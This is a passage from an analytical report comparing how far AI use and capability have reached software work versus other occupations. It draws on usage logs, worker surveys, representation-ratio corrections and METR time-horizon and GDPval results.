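| Social scientists | 0.26 |
| Physical scientists | 0.21 |
| Life scientists | 0.20 |
| Construction trades workers | 0.07 |

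Computer occupations are high on this list but behind several groups that mostly write, sell or answer questions. When occupations are grouped into broader fields, computer and mathematical work is at the top with sales and office support. Counts and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the 2026 Copilot data and found computer and mathematical work first, with a score of 0.64, ahead of administrative support and of arts, design and media at 0.55 each. The absolute scores depend strongly on the threshold, so the rise from 2024 shouldn't count as a measure of progress. The order is more informative. Laboratory sciences are well behind, and software's lead over other desk work is much smaller than in the Claude log.

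### Counting users, messages or tokens

Companies can count the people who use AI for a task, the messages they send about it, or the tokens the AI produces in response. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Whether coding dominates can depend on which of these a company counts.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classifies about 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their staff. The messages were taken six months after each organisation adopted it. In a given week, more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for what the paper calls technical digital work. Many also looked up legal, financial or market information, but these topics took up relatively few messages, so AI use looks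 more varied when measured by users than by messages.

Engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly ChatGPT users at the average organisation, and executives about 9%. Chatterji and colleagues did not know how many people each organisation employed in each role, so the figures don't show whether engineers are more likely to use ChatGPT than executives.

Measuring AI use in tokens raises software's share, because agents write far more than chatbots and programmers adopted agents first. Even within chat and Cowork, Anthropic found that a typical work conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. A typical app conversation therefore counts at least fifteen times as much as a typical explanation when use is measured in tokens.

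The difference is much larger for Codex, OpenAI's agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex's share of users with its share of tokens among everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex in a four-week period ending in June 2026.

| Group | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
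| OpenAI's own workers | Almost all | 99.8% |

Averaging over people and totalling tokens can also give very different results within one occupation. Among engineers with organisational accounts, Codex produced an average of 26.8% of each person's tokens but 88.3% of the group's total. Suppose nine engineers only chat and produce one unit of text each, while a tenth uses only Codex and produces 91 units. Codex's average share per engineer is then 10%, but its share of the total is 91%. The average describes a typical engineer better because the total mostly reflects the heaviest users.

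According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (August 2026), writing is the most common use of ChatGPT among enterprise customers, whereas coding and "system or agent operations" together make up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Codex produced 64% of these customers' output tokens in June. If the 75% share also held for tokens, technical work done through agents would account for about 48% of their output tokens, even though most people who use AI at these companies do not use agents.

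More tokens do not necessarily mean that AI has replaced more labour. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) points out that agents typically produce more output because they do longer tasks with many steps. An agent that tries five wrong repairs before finding the right one also produces more tokens than one that finds it immediately. Wages also don't reliably indicate how many tokens a task uses. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

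### What people hand over to Codex

Johnston and colleagues, who work at or with OpenAI, compare AI use among people with personal accounts, people whose organisations pay for their accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. They included OpenAI's staff to show what AI use may look like once the obstacles are small. These workers know the models well, have no usage limits, and have managers who want them to use AI. The researchers say this makes the company unrepresentative of organisations today.

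Software is the largest use in all three groups. An automated classifier sorted requests by the result the user wanted, and the most common categories were writing code, understanding existing code, checking it, managing applications and running engineering systems. Much of what people delegate is therefore work around programming, not just writing new code. OpenAI's own workers also use Codex for research, planning, communication, recruiting and sales.

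Some of this technical work comes from people in other occupations. Coding makes up almost 60% of messages to agents from design teams, according to *Enterprise signals*. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the work its business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. When a designer has Codex build a working version of a web page, the work is recorded as a software task. But AI has taken over a developer's work only if the designer would previously have asked a developer to build the page rather than done without it.

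The requests have also become larger. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated at more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

These percentages count users, so they can exaggerate how common long tasks are. If each request had a 0.3% chance of needing more than eight hours, someone who sent 100 requests in a month would have a 26% chance of making at least one request that long. The share of users could therefore rise just because people send more requests. The sample covers 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI calls the time estimates directional rather than exact. The estimates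 also measure what people asked for, not whether Codex completed it. The trend is steep enough that people are very probably handing over larger tasks, but the figures don't compare software with other occupations.

In the week before 11 June 2026, about 67% of organisational Codex users and 64% of individual users outside OpenAI never ran two tasks at once. Among OpenAI's workers, only 10.7% kept to one task at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. The median OpenAI worker had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while the heaviest 1% reached about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. These hours measure how long the agents ran, which may be more or less time than a person would need for the same work.

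Between November 2025 and June 2026, the number of tokens that ChatGPT and Codex produced for the median OpenAI worker rose 13-fold in legal roles, 27-fold in engineering, 32-fold in customer support and 56-fold in research. Part of the increase comes from people switching from a chatbot to an agent. Engineering and coding is the largest category of Codex work for OpenAI's research and data science staff, so the 56-fold increase is evidence about AI research that involves a lot of programming, and only weak evidence about research in a chemistry laboratory.

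### Why 137-fold growth is not catching up

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual accounts, 189-fold among organisational accounts and 12-fold inside OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues classified each user by the kind of request that person made most often, so "non-developer" includes anyone who mainly uses Codex for other office work or for personal matters.

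Growth this fast is better evidence of a low starting point than of a high present level. Suppose a product begins with 1,000 developers and 10 other users, and the developers multiply by 20 while the others multiply by 137. The product then has 20,000 developers and 1,370 others. The others have grown almost seven times as fast, but the gap has widened from 990 people to 18,630. Of the three groups, OpenAI's own workers had by far the smallest non-developer growth, which OpenAI thinks is probably because so many of them were already using Codex at the start.

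The same applies to growth by department. *Enterprise signals* reports that weekly Codex users at enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal roles between February and the summer of 2026, compared with 5-fold in engineering. At those rates, legal users could have overtaken engineers only if there was already at least one legal user for every 22 engineers in February. Usage levels suggest that legal workers remain far behind. In June, Codex produced 1.9% of tokens for the average legal worker with an organisational account, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer. In the same month, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that knowledge workers outside software made up about 20% of Codex users and that developers were still the largest group.

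The growth figures may also be somewhat too high. Johnston and colleagues assigned people to groups using their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. This method seems to miss anyone who tried Codex in 2025 but stopped using it before those 30 days, which would make the early numbers too small.

Inside OpenAI, other departments caught up with engineers in the share of their AI work done with Codex. In January 2026, legal and recruiting staff used Codex for almost none of their AI work, while engineers already used it for more than half. By June, the average lawyer or recruiter got more than 85% of their tokens from Codex. This shows how quickly people outside software can switch to agents when their employer pushes for it. However, the percentage only compares Codex with ChatGPT, so a lawyer who uses AI for ten minutes a week, always through Codex, would be counted at 100%.

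### Observed exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, Anthropic, 2026) introduced observed exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's range of work AI has reached. Shares of conversations or tokens don't show this. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed in 2023 and Claude's records show automated use for that task at work. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, seven of them are rated as exposed, and the records show such use for four of those seven, its exposure is 70% and its observed exposure is 40%.

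Computer programmers rank first, at about 75%. Customer service representatives also score high, because companies use Claude through the API to answer questions about payments and billing automatically, and the records therefore include many of the tasks listed for that occupation. An occupation can score high on this measure even when its work is a small part of total use, whereas its share of conversations would be low.

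The 75% is a share of programmers' listed tasks, not of their working hours. A task can count if it is automated often enough in Claude's records, even if most programmers still do it themselves. The measure also misses work that people automate with other companies' products and tasks that were wrongly rated as beyond AI in 2023. Both limits may make programmers look more automated relative to other occupations, because coding is the most common use of Claude and programming skills already scored high in the ratings.

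As coding moves to the API, the measure should rise further, because API users are much more likely to hand over a whole task. Anthropic thinks this move may signal that the affected jobs will change sooner. That seems reasonable for programmers, who now have agents that can finish a task without them. The move is weaker evidence that programming is easier to automate than other desk work, because people delegate more of the same task when they have a tool designed for it, as the gap between Claude Code and chat shows.

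Anthropic compared observed exposure with Claude users' answers to its 2026 survey, which it linked to the usage records of about 9,700 respondents. People in occupations with higher observed exposure also reported that AI could do more of their work, which gives the ranking some support from outside the logs. But respondents' estimates of that share were generally higher than their occupations' observed exposure. Anthropic suggests that this is partly because not everyone in an occupation does every task on its list, and partly because the survey reached people who use AI more than most. For example, a programmer who spends nearly all day on the few tasks that Claude handles well could accurately report a higher figure than the occupation's score.

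## Worker surveys, and correcting for who uses each AI product

Unlike AI companies' records, surveys of workers include people who don't use AI, so they can show what share of programmers or clerks do. One of the most detailed is the Real-Time Population Survey, in which economists have asked working-age Americans since August 2024 about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used it for their job in the previous week and 10% used it every workday, as Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). By May 2026, 45% of workers said that they used it for their job, according to Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

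The survey reaches about 5,000 adults online each quarter. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official statistics on age, education, income, employment and broad occupation. People choose to join the survey company's panel, so they may be keener on technology than other adults, even after weighting. However, the survey's figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that recruits people at randomly selected addresses.

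Surveys of AI adoption give very different numbers. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports on a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys, one each of firms, workers and executives. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms had adopted AI according to the US Census Bureau, while 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for work. The survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right, because the share of firms counts a firm with five employees as much as one with 50,000, and people can use a chatbot at work even if their employer hasn't adopted one.

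### Which workers use AI

Bick and colleagues pooled four rounds of the survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, to estimate AI use in detailed occupations. The four occupations with the highest use are all computer occupations: computer and information research scientists (87%), information security analysts (85%), network and computer systems administrators (82%) and computer programmers (81%). Public relations specialists, personal financial advisers and chief executives follow at about 80%, just ahead of software developers at 79%. Receptionists (8%) and animal caretakers (5%) are at the other end.

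The exact order of the top occupations means little, because Bick and colleagues include any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With only 20, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The data show more reliably that most people in computing use AI at work, but that most people in several well-paid office jobs do too.

Yin and Ogut break down the same late-2024 survey by broad field. In computer and mathematical work, 55% of workers had used generative AI for their job, compared with 52% in management, 48% in business and finance, and 23% in office and administrative support. Computing had a large lead over office support but almost none over management, and managers were about level with computing staff on use in the past week (47% and 46%) and on daily use (16% and 15%). These figures predate the coding agents of 2025, which may have widened the gap in daily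 use.

AI use varies a lot between research occupations. Computer and information research scientists, the occupation closest to AI research, have the highest rate of any occupation, but only 33% of operations research analysts use AI, although their work is also mathematical. In the late-2024 figures, 32% of life, physical and social scientists had used AI for work, but this is based on only 95 respondents. Preparing research reports has one of the highest rates of any task, with 61% of the people who do it using AI.

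However, workers can count as AI users even if it saves them little time. Workers' own estimates imply that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in early 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. With a little over 40% of workers using AI, this comes to about 5% of a user's hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week. Poleg charts the savings for 20 industries and finds them highest where jobs consist mostly of handling information. This is consistent with desk work in general being ahead, but banks employ programmers and software companies employ salespeople, so industry figures can't show how far programmers are ahead.

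### Similar exposure, different use

The survey also helps test the exposure ratings. Bick and colleagues used the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, with full credit for tasks that need added software, to predict how many workers in each occupation would use AI. The scores account for about half of the variation between occupations, but less than 5% if those tasks get no credit. The table shows some of the occupations where the prediction was furthest off.

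| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 55% | 87% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 57% | 82% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |

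Raters thought AI could help with the clerical jobs about as much as with the computing jobs, but computing staff are several times as likely to use it. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills or gain less from working faster, and that rules on compliance and confidential data may limit their use of AI. Workers who use AI more than predicted tend to have more freedom in how they do their jobs.

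AI may be automating clerical work even if few clerks report using it, because the survey counts only AI that workers know they are using. For example, a company that uses a model through the API to answer customers' billing questions may need fewer customer service representatives, even if none of them uses AI. Programmers usually start their coding agents themselves, so a survey of workers is more likely to detect automation in software.

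Occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in whether a worker uses AI. Even among people who design integrated computer systems, about 40% do not use AI for that task, and no task in the survey has a usage rate above 70%. Part of the reason seems to be that people have to learn what AI is good for. Bick and colleagues estimate that when a worker's use of AI across other tasks rises by 10 percentage points, the chance of using it for a given task rises by 5 to 7 points. If so, computing workers may extend AI to the rest of their jobs sooner than people who have not started using it.

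### Why the logs show a larger lead

Bick and colleagues compared the mix of tasks in the survey with the mix in the companies' records. Designing computer systems or applications accounts for 16.7% of Claude use in data released in March 2025, but 2.0% of the AI-assisted tasks that workers reported. The ten largest tasks make up 46% of use on Claude, 53% on ChatGPT and 61% on Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 22% in the survey.

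The survey counts each person once per task, so a programmer who works with AI all day on one task counts the same as a manager who uses it once a week to prepare a budget. A log counts every conversation. Bick and colleagues express a task's share of a log as the product of three quantities: the task's share of the economy's work, the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and the number of conversations each use takes.

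Some of the gap comes from matching conversations to tasks without knowing the user's job. When an economics professor asks AI to analyse data for a paper, the correct O*NET task is research in the professor's field, but a classifier may assign the conversation to the more generic task of analysing data, which O*NET lists under other occupations. Editing written material makes up 15% of ChatGPT use in these records, although the occupations for which O*NET lists this task employ only 2.4% of workers. Bick and colleagues conclude that shares of AI use by occupation are probably inaccurate when derived from such matches.

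### The representation ratio

Yin and Ogut use the representation ratio to measure who uses each product. The ratio is above 1 when an occupation's share of conversations exceeds its share of employment. The table applies the ratio to their figures for Claude in February 2026, where "enterprise" means API traffic from companies' own software. The last column gives the survey results from late 2024.

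| Field | Share of jobs | Share of consumer Claude | Ratio, consumer | Ratio, enterprise | Have used AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 15.2 | 55% |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 3.7 | 34% |
| Life, physical and social science | 0.9% | 6.3% | 7.0 | 4.9 | 32% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.80 | 1.5 | 23% |
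| Business and financial | 6.7% | 4.8% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.61 | 0.48 | 52% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 17% |

Yin and Ogut say that the ratio differs by a factor of 72 between the most and least represented fields, but that figure seems to come from an appendix table with different ratios. The shares above give a factor of about 420 between computing and transportation, or between 340 and 560 allowing for rounding. Yin and Ogut also describe business and finance as overrepresented, but its ratio is below 1 in both channels.

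Computing's ratio is about 12 times that of office work, but computing workers were only 2.4 times as likely as office workers to have used AI for their jobs. That leaves a factor of five unexplained, which is only a rough estimate because the survey and the log are more than a year apart. Computing workers may have more conversations each or prefer Claude to other products, and some conversations counted as computing come from students, hobbyists and people in other jobs. In late 2024, only 12% of people who used AI at work used Claude, compared with 73% for ChatGPT.

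The ratio can be very misleading. Managers were about as likely as computing staff to use AI, but the ratio for management is one sixteenth of the ratio for computing, probably because much of what managers ask for matches tasks in other occupations. The ratio for science, 7, may be high for the opposite reason, since a student's chemistry homework can match a chemist's task. It is therefore weak evidence that working scientists rely heavily on AI.

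### Dividing by the ratio

Yin and Ogut propose correcting product-based exposure scores for who uses the product. They assume that an occupation's score equals its true exposure multiplied by its representation ratio, plus errors that depend on which tasks users bring to the AI. Suppose two occupations both have a true exposure of 50%, with representation ratios of 10 and 0.5. Their scores would be 5 and 0.25, and dividing each score by its ratio would give 50% for both.

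The correction for who uses each AI product was applied mainly to observed exposure, Anthropic's measure of how many of an occupation's tasks show automated use at work. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries originally ranked among the most exposed occupations. After the correction, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers rank highest, and statistical assistants fall 340 places.

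Yin and Ogut tested how much this matters for research on jobs by comparing how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations. They used 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey, a government survey, for 2015 to 2024, and ten exposure measures based on Anthropic's and Microsoft's data. The table shows the difference in the employment rate, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more exposure. The last two columns leave out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted employment.

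| Measure | Original | Corrected | Original, without 2020–21 | Corrected, without 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.010 | −0.003 | −0.020 |
| Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.110 | −0.161 | −0.036 |

The correction shrinks the estimate by 93% for observed exposure and by 42% for Copilot. Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to Copilot's users resembling the workforce more closely. But without the pandemic years, the original estimate for observed exposure is close to zero, so there is almost nothing to correct. The 93% therefore can't measure how much of a real effect of AI comes from Claude's user base.

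A comparison within Anthropic's own data has a similar weakness. When Yin and Ogut rebuilt the measure separately for each channel, the consumer estimates were negative, from −0.08 to −0.10, and the enterprise estimates were positive, from 0.02 to 0.06. They attribute the difference in sign to the users, since both channels use the same models and classification method. However, none of the enterprise estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Without 2020 and 2021, all three consumer estimates turn slightly positive and two of the three enterprise estimates turn negative. With plain conversation shares, the estimates are negative for both channels.

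The choice of data does affect the results in another test, in which Yin and Ogut compared exposure with the US government's projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. One standard deviation more observed exposure is associated with projected growth that is 0.70 points lower over the decade, or 0.38 points lower after the correction. But when they replaced observed exposure with the share of workers who report using AI, projected growth was 1.67 points higher.

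### Whether the correction removes too much

Programmers may be overrepresented on Claude partly because AI is more useful for their work. Yin and Ogut's figures support this explanation, since occupations with higher representation ratios also tend to have more workers who report using AI, with rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.39. In the comparison with office work, dividing by the ratio removes the whole factor of 12, including the factor of 2.4 that reflects a real difference in how many workers use AI. Some of the remaining factor of five may also be real, if programmers have more conversations because they hand over more of their work to AI.

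Dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its representation ratio gives back its share of employment, as Yin and Ogut acknowledge. Applied to a plain conversation share, the correction therefore removes all information about AI use. The result would rank retail salespeople above programmers even if no salesperson had ever used AI.

Observed exposure has a different problem, because the correction assumes that a score rises in proportion to the representation ratio. Observed exposure is a share of an occupation's tasks, and each task counts only once however many conversations involve it. Programmers already score about 75%, so their score could rise by at most a third even if they used Claude a hundred times as much. If their ratio were 10, the correction would cut their score to 7.5%, which is clearly too low. Dividing by a very small ratio also magnifies errors, so a few misclassified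 conversations could push an occupation that hardly appears on Claude, such as cashiers, far up the ranking. The Copilot score already gives little weight to how often people do each activity, so it is unclear what the correction removes from that score.

Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range, without claiming that the corrected estimate is the true one. The estimated fall in employment ranges from 0.01 to 0.14 points, and the fall in projected growth from 0.38 to 0.70 points. The range allows for the possibility that much of programmers' heavy use reflects real exposure, in which case the truth would be nearer the original estimate.

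The range holds only if people's choice of tasks within an occupation biases the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations on the product. Yin and Ogut find this plausible because early users probably choose the most rewarding tasks in both cases. This assumption could fail if clerks used AI only for the few tasks it does best while programmers tried it on everything. Nobody can check this yet because there is no representative data on how workers divide their time between tasks.

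Another problem with Yin and Ogut's derivation is that it assumes a product's scores are unrelated to anything else that affects employment, which rules out a true effect between the two estimates. They rescale every measure to have the same spread, so under this assumption each estimate should equal the true effect multiplied by the correlation between the score and true exposure. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the true effect would have to be at least as large as the larger estimate. It could lie between the two estimates if occupations with heavy Claude use were also losing jobs for other reasons, such as a slump in technology hiring, but then the assumption would be false.

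The correction is therefore a reason for caution about employment studies that rely on one company's data, but it is not a better ranking of occupations. The worker survey is a more direct measure of the order in which occupations take up AI. In that survey, uptake is 30% among customer service representatives, who lead the corrected ranking, and 81% among programmers.

### What Claude users expect next

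In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying Claude users about what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months. The analysis covers about 9,700 respondents who each had at least five recorded sessions between mid-May and early June. Respondents chose from five bands, and nearly six in ten picked a higher band for 12 months ahead than for now. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

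People in more exposed occupations gave higher figures for the present, but they expected about the same rise as everyone else. In Anthropic's example, a software engineer and a construction manager expect roughly the same amount of progress in their own fields. If they are right, AI's abilities in software would stay ahead of its abilities in other work by about the same margin.

The same rise in AI's share of tasks can affect jobs differently. If that share rises from 60% to 75% in one job and from 20% to 35% in another, the tasks left for people fall by about 38% in the first and about 19% in the second. The answer bands may also hide a faster rise in exposed jobs, because workers who already chose the top band could not choose a higher one for next year.

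These are expectations about what AI will be able to do, from people who already use it. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put AI's current share of their tasks about 10 points lower than those in their first year of work, often because they thought AI lacked judgment and knowledge of the context. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and only 12% were women. A construction manager who used Claude at least five times in a few weeks may expect more from AI than most construction managers do.

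## Tests of AI on software tasks and on other work

Claude users' expectations of AI are opinions, but researchers can also test a model by giving it a piece of work and scoring the result. The best-known series of tests comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the results can't show whether AI is further ahead in software than in other work. Even so, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart of these results often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

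### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR works out how long each task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

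Each model attempts each task several times, and a program usually decides whether it passed. METR then fits a curve to the results. In a slightly rearranged form, the equation that METR (2026) gives is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model has an 82% chance on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task. The longest task on which it would succeed 80% of the time takes a person about 1.2 hours. That length may matter more than the 12-hour horizon to an employer who has no quick way to check the work.

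A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't even on every task at the horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

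METR times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. A programmer who has maintained the same system for years might finish much sooner. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### From one hour to 27 hours

| Date | Model | Time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model | About 1 hour | Original set |
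| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original set |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Original set |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Revised set |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, discusses the figure for Opus 4.5. Growth had already sped up by then. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a historical doubling time of about 210 days, falling to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

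The original tasks soon became too easy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the first measurements took people eight hours or less. METR released a larger set with more long tasks in January 2026, but within weeks the best models could complete nearly all of it. The measurement for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

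In the newest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours of human work on new tasks with checkable answers. It finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

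Because the tasks changed, the figures in the table don't form a single series. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon in February would have become about 68 hours nine months later, not 27. The new tasks may be harder for their length, or the 12-hour estimate may have been too high. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the excluded tasks included a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

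The horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the original curve slope more gently, which raised its estimate for long tasks. METR thinks the choice of tasks causes larger errors than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

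The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. AI's ability to do self-contained software tasks has therefore grown very fast, although the exact length of task it can now handle is uncertain.

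### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, compared software with other kinds of work. It relied almost entirely on existing benchmarks with published scores. METR found or estimated how long the benchmarks' tasks take people, then worked out which time horizon would produce each model's score.

| Domain | Time horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
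|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

AI performed far better on software tasks than on visual computer use, which means operating ordinary programs and websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Performance on software tasks was roughly level with performance on maths contests and science questions, so the study doesn't show that software was ahead of all other intellectual work. Answering science questions is a small part of a scientist's job, whereas writing working code is a large part of many programmers' jobs.

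Some of the human times are rough estimates. For one set of maths problems, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For a set of programming puzzles, he used his own typical times from practising for job interviews. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would not remove a 40-fold gap.

The estimate for computer use also has weaknesses. The main benchmark, OSWorld, published only overall scores, so METR had to assume that success falls with task length about as steeply as it does in software. OSWorld's creators had found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures, often after the model had planned the right steps. Part of the gap may therefore have come from poor clicking rather than a general inability to do office work. METR notes that poor clicking might not explain the low scores on a second benchmark, WebArena,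 where models could read the underlying structure of a web page.

Self-driving is the clearest case of slow growth, although METR measured it differently. It counted an hour of driving without the human driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. The data covered only Tesla and came from a website that combines surveys and tracking apps. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the results may reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving in general.

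The sample leaves out most of the economy. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### How long a 40-fold gap lasts

If two fields improve at the same rate, the ratio between their time horizons stays constant, and so does the delay between them. A 40-fold gap equals about 5.3 doublings, and a 100-fold gap equals about 6.6. If each doubling takes four months, the delay is 21 to 27 months, which is close to METR's description of computer use as about two years behind.

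By this calculation, computer use would reach software's March 2025 level between December 2026 and June 2027, by which time software would have advanced further. If the ratio between the two had stayed the same until November 2026, when software reached 27 hours, computer use would be at about 16 to 40 minutes.

Published scores show that AI models have become much better at using computers since the study. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of tasks on a corrected version of OSWorld, up from about 47% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. People completed about 72% on the original version. But most of these tasks take a person only a few minutes, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can operate unfamiliar programs for half an hour. The scores fit the projection, but they would also fit computer use catching up much faster than projected.

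The delay may be shorter than 21 months. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute software tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, though difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for computer use, which started at a minute or two, its first four doublings could come quickly. But Fithian's result covers only software tasks, and a half-hour task on a screen may involve many more chances to click the wrong thing.

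The delay also depends heavily on the growth rate. If a field's time horizon were 40 times shorter than software's and grew as slowly as that of Tesla's self-driving, the field would need nearly nine years to reach software's current level. METR studied only one domain with a very short horizon, so it could not tell whether such fields usually catch up or stay behind.

This matters for office clerks because much of their work is moving information between programs built for people to click through. If AI can write code for hours but fails after ten minutes in a billing system, software will be easier to automate than billing, even though raters in 2023 thought both were highly exposed. However, an employer may be able to avoid the problem by connecting the model directly to the billing system. In that case, the computer-use delay is weak evidence of when billing could be automated.

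### Tests based on whole jobs and paid projects

Two other tests use tasks drawn from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, including software developers, lawyers, nurses and order clerks. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. A typical task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a care plan or an engineering drawing. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

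In the first results, experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. Most of the 44 occupations in the test have nothing to do with software, so an average this high means that AI can produce good work on well-defined tasks in many kinds of desk job, and that software's lead on such tasks cannot be very large.

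GDPval is less useful for ranking individual occupations. The public set has five tasks for each, so a model with a true success rate of 50% in an occupation would often score at least 20 percentage points higher or lower by chance. Experts in different occupations may also apply different standards. A lawyer may reject a brief for one wrong citation, while a sales manager may accept a report with a small mistake.

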